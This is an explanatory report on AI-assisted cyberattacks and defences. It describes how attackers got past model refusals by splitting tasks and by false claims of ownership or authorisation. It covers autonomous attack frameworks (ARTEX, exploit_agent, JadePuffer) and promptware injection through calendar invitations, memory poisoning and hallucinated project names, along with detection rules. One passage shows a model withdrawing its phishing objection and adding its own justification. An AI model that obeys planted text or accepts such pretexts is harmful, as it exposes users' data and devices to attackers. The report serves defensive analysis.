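In the GTG-1002 case, outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's account of what the attackers had asked the model to do. For its August 2026 study, Cisco Talos had independent material in the form of prompt logs, which AI coding tools keep on the computers where they run. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) explains that some hackers had accidentally exposed their logs online. The logs came from Claude Code, Gemini, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports that they showed people using models to write malicious software, expand criminal operations and search for vulnerabilities.

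They got help in ways similar to GTG-1002, but with less effort. Some split the work across sessions and files. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the other common method was to claim ownership of the target, and that in many cases they did not have to prove it. Others said they were taking part in a hacking contest or a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people to report flaws. A few stored a false authorisation in the tool's settings so that it applied to every later session. Google had reported similar pretexts in 2025, when attackers posed as students.

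The clearest example of task decomposition was Hephaestus, a toolkit that the company Oasis Security analysed. Its operators defined more than a dozen agents with different roles and wrote 15 playbooks for them. No agent had the full objective, and none of the tasks looked like a complete attack on its own.

In other logs, the model failed for reasons unrelated to splitting. In one bulk email operation, it first judged the work close to phishing, then withdrew the objection when the operator claimed that the recipients were the operator's own users. It also added a justification of its own, disregarding data file names in the text that contradicted it.

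Refusals often came too late or had little effect. One inexperienced operator used a model to build software for flooding websites with traffic, and eventually controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs. The model refused only after supplying the basic functions. When a model refused partway through another operator's job, the operator finished it with an uncensored model.

These logs come from people careless enough to expose them, so they may not represent more disciplined groups. They do suggest that GTG-1002's false account was not unusual. The attackers' skill affected the result more than such accounts did. Novices produced working software they couldn't improve, while experts built platforms that Talos called "astonishing".

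### ARTEX and agents under open orders

An attacker doesn't have to lie to a model that is compliant enough. The best-documented example involves ARTEX, the framework in the FBI's November 2026 alert. ARTEX contains no model of its own, so the user has to connect one.

The Chinese engineer who developed ARTEX published it on GitHub on July 26, 2026 and withdrew it in early October, saying that it was meant for learning, research and authorised testing. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that attackers had been using it since at least August and that copies remained available after the withdrawal. One package, downloaded about 9,000 times, contained a backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running ARTEX.

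The FBI's alert covers several separate attacks. Attackers using ARTEX took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Others compromised the cloud backup service of the software company ConnectWise and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer accounts.

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes another campaign, in which a group linked to China used ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model. The group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, beginning on October 17. CrowdStrike, a security company, could follow the campaign because the attackers' control server intermittently exposed its tools, target files and transcripts.

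The transcripts contain orders from a person, labelled as such. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that the operator told the agents to extract administrators' passwords and look for computers without CrowdStrike's security software. A main agent worked with planners and workers, and all shared a record of facts, findings and goals.

ARTEX thus also splits its work, but to organise it rather than to hide it. Its agents shared their objective, whereas no agent in Hephaestus held the full one. The difference is not absolute, because a framework built for authorised testing may still include a general assurance to its models that the work is permitted. But an order to seek out unprotected machines is barely disguised, so a better detector of false pretexts would not have helped much. The provider would have had to object to requests that were openly suspicious.

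Reports of the campaign's success differ widely. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) reports about 140 compromised targets in 11 days, counting both confirmed intrusions and those in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports nine, counting only organisations where CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers took further action after getting in. The number of break-ins is probably between the two.

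The speed is clearer. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that human intruders typically entered up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. He also said the attacks involved nothing technically new. In one intrusion, planning alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens, roughly 60,000 times as many as a full run of PromptLock. Yet many of the weaknesses the agents found were old mistakes, including keys unchanged since 2022.

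CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks involving AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month ended. Some of the increase may be due to analysts getting better at recognising these attacks. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes ARTEX as one of several similar frameworks and advises companies on how to withstand intrusions at machine speed.

### JadePuffer, the ransomware nobody could pay

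The dispute over autonomy had returned in July 2026, when the cloud security company Sysdig announced "the first documented case of agentic ransomware". Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER* quotes Sysdig's description of an extortion operation that a language model drove from end to end. The agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, then moved to the victim's main database server and attacked the data there. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that no human had directed the agent.

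Aaron Walton of the security company Expel disagreed. In an article by Scholes (2026), *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Walton points out that a person, apparently unskilled, still directed the model. The attack provided no bitcoin address, so the victim had nowhere to send a ransom, and it stored no decryption keys, so the attackers could not have restored the data.

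These mistakes suggest that nobody supervised the agent closely, which partly supports Sysdig. They also show why supervision is useful to a criminal, since an agent that retries failed steps can get far into a network and still leave out the part that makes money. Sysdig's researchers don't seem to deny that a person was involved. In the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), they explain how they identified both the agent and "the direction of a threat actor".

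JadePuffer also shows a limit to hiding an attack by splitting it into tasks. If one model really drove the whole operation, the text it worked on must have included both the destruction of the data and the demand for money, so splitting could not have hidden the purpose from it, although a false story about a training exercise might have.

*JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a second campaign by the same person two weeks later, this time with a program built to destroy AI model files.

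### Attacks without an approval step

On November 16, 2026, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) made the strongest claim so far, about the framework that exploited patched flaws without human input. Google's analysts named it "exploit_agent". *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that several agents compare widely used software before and after a security update, infer which flaw the update fixed, write an exploit for it and run the exploit against systems that have not been updated. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

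Otto reports that no human was in the loop at any stage, while according to *Google* (Mancini, 2026), the new threat level, which the company calls "Stage 5", covers attacks with at least one human operator. These accounts can both be true. Someone had to build exploit_agent and start it, and its settings file has instructions for the user on where to enter the API keys. Once it was running, nobody had to approve an exploit before the system used it.

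That is a real change from GTG-1002, whose operators approved every move from surveying a target to attacking it. Exploit_agent also has a narrower job, and it can test its own output because an exploit either gets into a website or fails. GTG-1002's Claude had to judge which stolen documents mattered, a task where invented results are harder to filter out.

Models still produce many exploits that don't work. After an update on October 21 fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most of them failed. A person reading through them would waste a lot of time, but an automated system can try them and discard the failures. Each failed attempt can leave a trace on the target, which makes the attack easier to detect. Google found that such systems generate a lot of detectable activity even when they succeed.

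A noisy attack can still succeed if it ends before anyone reads the logs. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes another case from Google's research, in which attackers' agents compromised a cloud system, then planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details, all in less than six hours. In 2025, Anthropic had ten days to map GTG-1002's campaign and could ban the accounts it depended on. Exploit_agent combined leading commercial models with models that ran on the attackers' own hardware, so closing its accounts with a provider would have stopped only part of it.

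## Planted instructions that take over an assistant: promptware

Promptware uses prompt injection, for example through an email, a web page or a calendar invitation, to take over an assistant the victim already has. This saves the attacker from finding models, connecting them to tools and paying for their use, which the people behind exploit_agent had to do. The assistant follows the planted instructions with whatever access its owner has given it, while the owner may see only the answer to an ordinary question.

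The Nx attackers also used their victims' assistants, but they first had to get malware onto the computer to start them, whereas promptware can begin with text alone.

### Seven stages

Security analysts often describe an attack as a "kill chain", a series of steps that defenders can try to interrupt. Brodt and colleagues propose a kill chain for promptware in which prompt injection is only the first step.

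1. **Initial access.** The planted text reaches the model, either because the attacker types it or because the application retrieves it from somewhere.
2. **Privilege escalation.** The text makes the model do something that its training or the application's instructions rule out. Jailbreaks belong here.
3. **Reconnaissance.** The text has the model find out which files, tools and services the application can reach, so that the attack can adapt to them.
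4. **Persistence.** The instructions outlast the conversation in which they arrived. They may sit in a stored email or document and take effect whenever the application retrieves it, or they may enter the assistant's long-term memory, which the application adds to every conversation.
5. **Command and control.** The assistant keeps fetching new instructions from a place where the attacker can change them.
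6. **Lateral movement.** The attack spreads to another program on the same device or to other people's assistants, for example when an email assistant copies the instructions into outgoing messages.
7. **Actions on objective.** The attacker gets what they came for, such as stolen data, money or control of the computer.

An attack can skip stages or combine them. For example, it needs no reconnaissance if the attacker already knows the application. But command and control depends on persistence, because an assistant that doesn't retain the planted instructions won't fetch new ones.

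Suppose a temp at a letting agency follows every instruction in the post, whoever wrote it. An attacker could write to ask for the tenants' phone numbers, and the temp would send them. The attacker could also get the temp to add a rule to the office handbook, telling staff to ring a certain number each morning and do what the person who answers says. The rule gives the attack persistence, because it stays in the handbook after the agency throws the letter away. The attacker can then use the daily calls for command and control.

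### A calendar invitation for Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. They assumed an attacker with a laptop and the victim's email address but no expertise in attacking machine learning systems.

In one demonstration, the researchers sent an invitation with instructions for Gemini in its title. (A user's settings determine whether an invitation from a stranger appears in the calendar automatically.) When the phone's owner asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the title along with the rest of the calendar. After the owner's next routine reply, Gemini opened a Zoom link, and the phone began streaming video to the researchers' meeting.

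The delay helped the attack get past one of Gemini's safeguards. Gemini uses one model as an orchestrator, which plans the work and assigns parts of it to agents for things such as the calendar, smart home devices and the phone's apps. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, so the calendar agent couldn't have opened Zoom itself. But the calendar agent's output, including the planted title, went back to the orchestrator. The planted instructions were to act later, so the orchestrator could start another agent when the owner sent the next message.

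In an essay for the website Lawfare, Brodt and colleagues trace this attack through five of their stages. The invitation provided initial access, and delaying the action got it past Gemini's restrictions. The instructions persisted because the invitation stayed in the calendar. The attack moved laterally from Gemini to Zoom, and its objective was the video. It included no reconnaissance and no command and control.

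Two of the five are rather generous. The delay got around a rule in the software around the model, which is different from persuading the model to do something it would refuse. An invitation stays in a calendar unless somebody deletes it, so the attackers needed no extra step to achieve persistence.

### Fourteen scenarios and Google's fixes

Nassi and colleagues assessed 14 attack scenarios, which they sorted into five classes: poisoning a single conversation, poisoning Gemini's long-term memory, misusing the agent that read the planted text, starting a different agent, and, on Android only, starting another app on the phone. The researchers rated the risk of each scenario and then estimated how far a set of defences would reduce it.

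| Initial risk | Scenarios | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening the windows at home, stealing emails, spreading a worm | Medium |
| Very high | Stealing details of meetings, phishing | Medium |
| High | Abusive messages, switching on a boiler, switching lights on or off, locating the user | Low |
| Medium | Spam, deleting calendar events, starting a download | Very low |
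| Low | Disinformation | Very low |

Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) therefore posed a high risk or worse, although the researchers report 73%. They also count all 14 as demonstrated attacks, but they infer phishing from the spam test and the worm from the theft of emails, and for disinformation they cite someone else's earlier work.

The ratings combine impact with likelihood, which is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. A typical attack scored 3 for needing only standard equipment, being possible at any time and taking less than a day to prepare. It scored 2 for needing moderate expertise, requiring the victim's email address and relying on something users often do. The average is 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". The likelihood score measures how easy an attack would be, not how often anyone tries one or how often Gemini would have ignored the instructions.

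The reduced ratings are more fragile. To account for defences, the researchers lowered the average of the six scores to about 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for an "unlikely" attack. One more point on any score would have moved the attacks to "moderately likely" and returned the most harmful ones to high risk. The researchers chose these scores by judgement and didn't report repeating the attacks against the defences.

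The researchers had told Google about the attacks on February 22, 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. According to the company's statement in the paper, Gemini now asks users to approve more of the risky operations, including those that control devices or involve several applications. Google also improved its detection of suspicious links, added a classifier to filter out malicious instructions, and tested the changes internally with the original attacks and many variations. In the statement, Google calls the techniques "theoretical", although the attacks had already switched on a researcher's boiler.

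The approval step would interrupt the Zoom attack even if Gemini followed the planted text, as long as the owner wondered why a question about the calendar required a video call.

Brodt and colleagues also describe GeminiJack, a weakness from December 2025 in another Google product, Gemini Enterprise. An attacker only had to share a document or an invitation, and an employee's assistant could then leak company data without the employee clicking on anything.

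### ChatGPT's memory

The Zoom attackers could have changed their instructions only by sending another invitation. A year earlier, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had shown how to make an assistant fetch new instructions.

ChatGPT had recently gained a memory, which stores information about a user and adds it to later conversations. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how a web page or document could plant instructions there. From then on, ChatGPT's macOS app sent everything the user typed, and every answer, to a server that Rehberger controlled. The app sent the text by loading an invisible image from an address that contained it. This continued in new conversations because the app added the planted memory to those too.

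OpenAI had known about the image technique since April 2023. In December 2023, it introduced a check on links, but at first only in the web version of ChatGPT. In May 2024, Rehberger reported that websites could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security issue. In June, he sent a demonstration that combined planted memories with data theft. OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September.

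The fix blocked the route by which the data left, but websites could still plant memories. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* describes a planted memory that made ChatGPT check a series of pages on GitHub for instructions. With these instructions, Rehberger could change the user's stored name, for example, or have ChatGPT generate an image. OpenAI's check allowed the connection because it treated GitHub as a safe site. Rehberger found other permitted sites through which he could collect stolen data. He reported all this to OpenAI in October 2024 and recommended, among other things, that ChatGPT ask users before storing a memory.

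GitHub served as a relay here, much as OpenAI's service did for SesameOp. ChatGPT fetched the instructions and carried them out, so the attack needed no implant.

Attacks that planted memories kept recurring, even after OpenAI gave web browsing to a separate model that had no access to the user's memories. Tenable's 2025 advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, reports that a web page could make the browsing model include instructions in its answer, which ChatGPT then read and followed. Gemini's separation of agents had failed in the same way. In both systems, the isolated part had to report back in text, and that text contained the attacker's instructions.

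Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes another route, in which a file that the user shared with ChatGPT planted a memory that made ChatGPT leak data before answering each question. Radware reported the weakness in September 2025, and OpenAI patched it in mid-December, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*.

### HalluSquatting

Calendar invitations and emails only reach people whose addresses the attacker knows. To reach strangers, an attacker could put instructions on a public page, but few assistants will read an obscure page, and popular pages are hard to tamper with. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this that exploits models' mistakes about names.

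A programmer may ask a coding assistant for a GitHub project by name without naming the account that owns it. If the model can't supply the correct account name, it may make one up. An attacker who knows which made-up names models tend to produce can register one in advance and publish a project there with instructions for the assistant. Researchers have named this attack adversarial hallucination squatting, or HalluSquatting.

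They first asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for commands to download 15 projects, 100 times for each model and project. The models named the wrong owner in 0.9% of cases for five projects from 2018 or earlier, and in 92.4% for ten popular projects from 2025. The models had probably seen the old projects in training but not most of the new ones. A newer model might know these ten, but it would have the same problem with projects that became popular after its own training.

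The figure of 92.4% overstates the danger, because many of the wrong answers were placeholders or named accounts that already belonged to somebody else. An attacker could have registered the invented name in 27% of the runs. Models from different companies also gave many of these same wrong answers, so a single registration could reach users of several assistants.

In tests with a command-line version of the coding tool Cursor, the assistant found the right project 93.4% of the time when it searched the web before downloading anything, and 0.9% of the time when it didn't. The same model might search or not depending on how the request was phrased.

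For the full attack, the researchers used a project that supports Apple's AirPods on other companies' devices. They registered the owner name that models had most often invented for it. They then tested six coding assistants, running 20 trials with each setup. Depending on the setup, the assistant downloaded the wrong project and followed the planted instructions in 20% to 65% of trials. This case favoured the attacker, since five of the six models had named that owner in at least 76% of the earlier runs.

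Spira and colleagues found worse results for personal assistants. They tested OpenClaw and two related assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, which can install "skills", small packages of instructions and code, from a marketplace called ClawHub. The assistants often shortened or altered a skill's name when looking for it. When OpenClaw ran on one of Anthropic's models, 127 of 140 requests led to a name that an attacker could have registered. The researchers chose the 14 skills in the test partly because their names were likely to cause such errors, so the rate for skills in general is probably lower.

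The full attack on these assistants worked in 40% to 100% of trials, depending on the assistant, the model and the type of attack. The lowest figure was for an OpenAI model that read the skill's code before running it and sometimes refused.

The "botnets" in the title are networks of computers that an attacker controls, and the researchers did not build one. They say they published only harmless copies of the real projects and skills, and added the malicious instructions on their own test machines. So they did not test whether GitHub or ClawHub would have removed a malicious version, and they have no figures for how many real users make such requests. They do cite other researchers who easily got past the scans that marketplaces use.

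Attackers do publish malicious skills on ClawHub. Spira and colleagues cite a count of 824, though this doesn't show that the attackers choose names that models invent. Forkast reports that Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security found an invented name outside the laboratory, for a package on npm, the registry the Nx attackers used to distribute their malware. But no published case seems to show a criminal registering an invented name to plant instructions for an assistant.

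The companies' replies suggest that nobody is clearly responsible for preventing it. GitHub said that anyone can create projects under unused names and that the risk comes from the models and coding tools. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI considered the report outside the scope of their security bounty programmes, partly because it concerned model behaviour. Cursor's programme excluded attacks that make the assistant fetch untrusted code. Google opened an internal bug report, and the makers of the coding assistant Cline said they would consider warnings. ClawHub went furthest, saying that its scans would block malicious skills but that it was also considering reserving risky names and making assistants check a skill's details before installing it.

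### Counting stages in 36 cases

Brodt and colleagues tested their kill chain on 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They call the cases prominent but give no rule for selecting them. For each case, they recorded which of the seven stages occurred and usually how. They don't say how they settled doubtful cases or whether a second person coded them all independently.

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
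|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 |

The paper's main finding is that "at least twenty-one" of the attacks passed through four or more stages. No attack included more than five stages. The count is 22 in the table and at least fifteen in the introduction, but the introduction's figure covers only the last period.

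An attack can have four of the seven stages and still be fairly simple. All 36 cases include initial access and an action on the objective, because without them there would be little to report. All but three also have an entry for privilege escalation, though some of those entries, like the one for the Gemini attack, describe no jailbreak. An attack therefore usually needed only one more stage to reach four. In five of the 22 cases with four or more stages, that stage was the weaker kind of persistence, in which the planted text remained in a stored message or document. If this didn't count, 17 attacks would have four or more stages.

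The less common stages are a better indication of how far promptware has developed. Only one case included reconnaissance, and only two used prompts for command and control. In one, Rehberger controlled ChatGPT remotely. In the other, an attack in January 2026, Microsoft Copilot kept fetching new prompts from the attacker's server. In several other cases, the assistant installed ordinary malware, which then handled command and control without the model.

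The growth over time is real but perhaps smaller than it looks in the table. Three cases are too few to represent 2023, and an elaborate attack is more likely than a simple one to become prominent. The ideas are also older than the cases. The slides for a conference talk by Greshake (2023) already covered infecting a model's memory, fetching instructions from an attacker's server and spreading from one model to another, although the agenda listed worms and botnets as future attacks. Since then, companies have given their assistants memories, tools and access to people's accounts, which such an attack can use.

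Most of the 36 cases are demonstrations by researchers, so the dataset is better evidence of what is possible than of what criminals do. One exception is the loss of $47,000 by an AI agent named Freysa in November 2024. The paper calls it a heist, but it took place in a public contest to persuade the agent to hand over its money.

### Is promptware malware?

Brodt and colleagues want to replace an older comparison of prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a website's form becomes a command to its database. Text planted in an assistant can affect anything the assistant can reach, but they think the SQL comparison makes the problem look like a single flaw that a good enough filter could fix, with damage mostly limited to one database. They also argue that treating prompt injection as malware gives defenders several chances to stop an attack. Defenders who assume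 that planted text will sometimes reach the model can still keep it out of the assistant's memory, cut off its source of new instructions or restrict what the assistant may do.

The responses to the two main demonstrations partly support this. Google could interrupt the Zoom attack by requiring approval, without solving prompt injection. In 2024, OpenAI stopped the theft of conversations by blocking one route for the data, but it left the planted memories in place, and Rehberger used them to build remote control within weeks. Breaking one link stops a particular attack, but the attacker keeps whatever the earlier steps achieved.

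In *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026), the security company Kodem reviewed an earlier version of the paper, which had five stages. Kodem agrees that planted text is only an entry point but finds the word "malware" imprecise. Promptware has no executable file, whether it takes effect again depends on what the application retrieves, and it spreads only where people's ways of working allow it. Kodem also doubts that two analysts would assign the same stages to the same incident, a fair criticism that the later version doesn't answer.

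Kodem's best argument is that the real boundary in privilege escalation is what the surrounding software permits, whereas the paper treats it as the model's willingness to comply. Kodem adds that many serious attacks need no jailbreak. The Zoom attack fits Kodem's account better than the paper's, because opening a meeting link is a normal thing to ask of an assistant. Kodem has a commercial interest in this view because it sells software that enforces such limits, but the Zoom example supports it.

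Another worry is that the analogy draws attention away from the underlying weakness, the missing boundary between instructions and data. Brodt and colleagues call this the fundamental issue and say that current technology can't fix it. But a seven-stage diagram could lead readers to think that promptware can be fixed one stage at a time, just as vendors can often patch the flaw that lets ordinary malware in. Kodem complains that Brodt and colleagues make too much of the missing boundary, because software can enforce boundaries around the model even if none exists inside.

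Kodem is right that such boundaries are possible, but some work better than others. Gemini and ChatGPT both had software that separated the part reading outside content from the part with more access, yet text still passed from one to the other. A rule that Zoom may not open without the owner's approval is more reliable, because it applies even if the model mistakes an event's title for a request from the owner. The analogy is therefore a reasonable guide to where defenders can intervene, as long as they don't expect a patch for the first stage.

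Antivirus software can recognise and remove a malicious file, but a planted memory is a sentence or two among others that the assistant has stored about its user. In 2024, Rehberger advised people to regularly read through what ChatGPT remembers about them and delete anything that looks wrong.

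## Detection on the victim's machines and network

Defenders can't read every file and follow every connection on a company's computers, so they have to decide what to search for. Without the model provider's help, they can look for a hidden component in files, running processes and network traffic. They usually can't see what the malware sent to the model, because the requests are encrypted in transit and the record of them is in the provider's logs.

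### Prompts, keys and addresses in files

Antivirus scanners traditionally look for pieces of known malicious code. Malware that gets its commands from a model, as LAMEHUG did, gives them less to find. But scanners can still look for the artefacts in the malware's file, which stay the same however much the model's answers vary.

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched for such artefacts in 2025. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe two searches in *LABScon25 Replay*. The first used YARA rules, which match files containing particular text or bytes, to find API keys, since each provider's keys have a recognisable structure. A year-long retrospective search of VirusTotal found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different keys.

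Most of the samples were harmless leaks, according to *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* (Paganini, 2025), so the total is not a count of AI malware. A programmer who forgets to remove a key before sharing a program produces the same match as an attacker who needs the key there. Neither account gives the number of malicious files.

In the second search, the team looked for text structured like a prompt and used small language-model classifiers to assess whether its purpose seemed malicious. They found tools for tracking people down, controlling a phone's screen, and finding or planting flaws in code. Some of these would be useful to an honest security tester, so a person still has to work out who wrote a suspicious prompt and why.

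The best-known find was MalTerminal, a program that uses GPT-4 to write either ransomware or a reverse shell, which lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack. Related files included scanners that use GPT to check whether code is malicious, and a search for prompts about malware would also match those scanners.

MalTerminal also contained the address of an interface that OpenAI had since retired, which led The Hacker News (2025) to report that the malware was written before November 2023. The address is decent evidence of age because a program written later would have failed to connect, although its author could have copied an old example without testing it. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro call MalTerminal potentially the earliest known malware of its kind, while Markovic names LAMEHUG as the earliest. Both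 can be right if Markovic means malware that attackers actually used.

### CAIRN

Cisco Talos released its own search toolkit in September 2026. The toolkit works entirely from metadata (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*). Analysts don't have to download or run the malware, so they can search many files quickly and without risk of infection.

"Metadata" here includes text extracted from the file, antivirus labels, and a record of what the program did in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious software. Someone else must already have opened and run the file to produce this metadata. If a program keeps its prompt encrypted and the sandbox run ends before the program uses it, the metadata may contain no trace of the prompt.

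CAIRN collects candidates with up to 24 filters. One matches providers' addresses, and another matches Python scripts that load common AI libraries. A third detects signs of a model running on the computer itself, which a search for providers' addresses would miss. A fourth matches the format in which models request tools, but only where it appears alongside attack-related terms. Another detects text aimed at AI-based analysis tools, which some malware contains.

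The toolkit then sorts the evidence into three tiers:

1. **AI artefacts.** The file contains something such as a provider's address.
2. **Behavioural context.** A combination of artefacts, for example with a known C2 method, suggests that the program uses AI in operation.
3. **Known families.** The file matches the confirmed fingerprint of malware that analysts have already named.

The second tier matters most for finding new families, because a family can't reach the third tier until somebody has studied it. CLOSEDQUORUM was the first CAIRN find that Talos published. A search for keys alone could have missed its public version, which contains only placeholder keys, according to Fetterman.

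Talos counts malware as "AI-integrated" if it uses, targets or exploits AI systems. A program that steals API keys can qualify without calling a model, so the size of CAIRN's collection is a poor measure of how many attacks use a hidden language model.

### What an address can't prove

Rubrik Zero Labs' *The Evolving Threat Landscape* reports more than 1,000 malicious files on VirusTotal that call model services. In some of them, the AI feature is only a lure to get people to install the malware. The lure and the attack can use the same provider. For example, the image generator that served as LAMEHUG's cover made its images through Hugging Face, which the attack also used, according to Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload*. An analyst who asked why the program contacted Hugging Face would have found a harmless and accurate explanation in the image generator.

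A malicious program can also call a model without getting anything useful from it. A summary on daily.dev of an earlier Unit 42 study describes malware that asks GPT-3.5-Turbo to name ways of evading detection, records the names, and never acts on them. Removing the model would make almost no difference to the attack. To learn what a model contributes, an analyst has to trace how the program uses its answer.

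A file can be malicious even if it lacks an embedded API key or prompt. SesameOp had a key but no prompt, while the Nx malware had prompts but needed no key because it used the victims' own assistants. Rubrik Zero Labs expects attackers to move their model calls to the C2 server, which would keep the key off the victim's computer. The malware would then look like any other remote access trojan, and defenders could look for it in the usual ways.

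Downloaded models are another kind of file to check. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that malspark, a security research site, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. Two had a remote access trojan attached to the model file, and three contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by November 27, 2026. Malspark calls these downloads "victims", which overstates the harm because the part that triggers the trojan was added to the two models only on November 26.

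### Which program contacts the model

An address is more informative when a defender knows which program contacted it. *Connection to Common Large Language Model Endpoints*, a detection rule from the search and security software company Elastic, raises an alert when a model service's address is looked up by a common scripting tool, or by a program that is in certain folders and lacks a trusted publisher's signature. The rule lists more than 120 addresses. It exempts browsers, programs in the standard installation folders and programs from several known publishers, so an employee who opens ChatGPT in Chrome doesn't set it off.

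This rule could catch malware like LAMEHUG, an unfamiliar program that arrived by email and contacted Hugging Face. The program in Check Point's demonstration would be harder to catch because it reached AI assistants through a hidden browser window.

Elastic rates the severity of such an alert as medium. Palo Alto Networks' *Untrusted process contacted LLM API* describes a similar alert with a 30-day training period. The company rates it only "informational", or "low" if the model service is rare. Palo Alto's lower rating seems more sensible for an organisation with many programmers, whose half-finished scripts would match the alert's description every day.

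The search that Microsoft published after SesameOp counts each program's connections to OpenAI's API, the devices they came from and the days on which they occurred. A program that contacts OpenAI from one file server every day for two months is more suspicious than a tool that appears on 300 programmers' laptops, which is probably legitimate. The analyst must still know what each program is for, because SesameOp ran inside a legitimate program and its connections would appear under that program's name.

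### Who started the assistant, and what it did next

Security software can also record a program's parent, which is the program that started it. A programmer normally starts a coding assistant from a terminal or an editor, but in the Nx attack, a script in a newly installed package started the assistant with approval requests switched off. Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* covers the switched-off requests. Many programmers also switch them off because they find them tedious, so the setting is more suspicious when the parent is also unusual.

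Another rule by Elastic (2026) examines the programs that an assistant starts, directly or through other programs. It raises an alert only after at least two different kinds of detection, because building software or installing a package can easily cause one. Elastic still describes the rule's noise as medium.

Assistants' network connections and settings can also show signs of an attack. Elastic's detection rule *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* flags assistants on macOS that contact a site they don't usually contact. This could mean that a planted instruction or an unauthorised plugin is sending data out, or that somebody asked the assistant to read a web page.

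The detection.fyi rule *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* raises an alert when an unfamiliar program changes an AI assistant's settings. According to its notes, ordinary tools can also trigger it when they download a project that includes such settings. MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's malicious settings for Claude Code reached programmers through shared projects in this way, so reading the changed file is safer than silencing these alerts, though it takes longer.

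A victim's machine may also hold prompt logs like those Biasini used from attackers' machines, and an investigator might find the malware's request in them. Malware running with the user's permissions could delete the log before the investigator sees it, so an empty log is weak evidence that the malware made no request.

The actions that follow don't depend on who or what wrote the commands. If a program inventories a computer, copies every document to one folder and uploads them, Windows carries out the same operations whether the commands came from a person, a script or Qwen. CLOSEDQUORUM has to read the memory that holds login credentials, whatever its models vote to do. For SesameOp, Microsoft lists an alert for the technique used to load the malicious library into a legitimate program, which doesn't involve OpenAI.

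Unit 42 describes a good example of this kind of detection, although the malware only posed as an AI application and didn't need a model. The program, a supposed recipe finder, appeared at more than 50 organisations. Scanners didn't flag it at first because it carried a valid signature from its publisher. Palo Alto Networks' software marked it as suspicious because hardly any other program in those organisations had the same publisher and because its contents looked compressed or encrypted. A sandbox analysis then confirmed that it was malicious.

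Behavioural detection works less well when legitimate activity resembles an attack. A coding assistant that reads a thousand files may be doing what its owner asked. An attacker can also do serious harm with very little activity to detect by encrypting only a few important files, as PromptLock did.

Models installed on the victim's computer are a further problem because malware can use them without any outside connection. *Living Off the LLM*, a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recommends logging every prompt and response, with the user and the time, and raising an alert when someone requests unusual amounts of code. Defenders would then have a record that they would otherwise have to get from a model provider. The paper also recommends blocking generated code that uses common administrative tools such as PowerShell. In an IT department, that would block much of what people use the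 model for.

### Allowlists and inspection

Microsoft advises organisations to review their firewall logs often and to configure firewalls and proxies (servers that handle connections for other computers) so that computers can reach only the services they are authorised to use. Organisations usually enforce this limit with an allowlist, which names the permitted services so that the firewall or proxy can block all others.

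An allowlist of AI services would have left LAMEHUG without commands in an office that had no use for Hugging Face and so didn't permit it. At a company that permitted only Gemini, CLOSEDQUORUM would have lost three of its four models, though it can apparently work with one. SesameOp would have worked anywhere that allowed connections to OpenAI, unless the list also specified which machines could make them. Few file servers need a language model, so restricting access by machine often disrupts little legitimate work.

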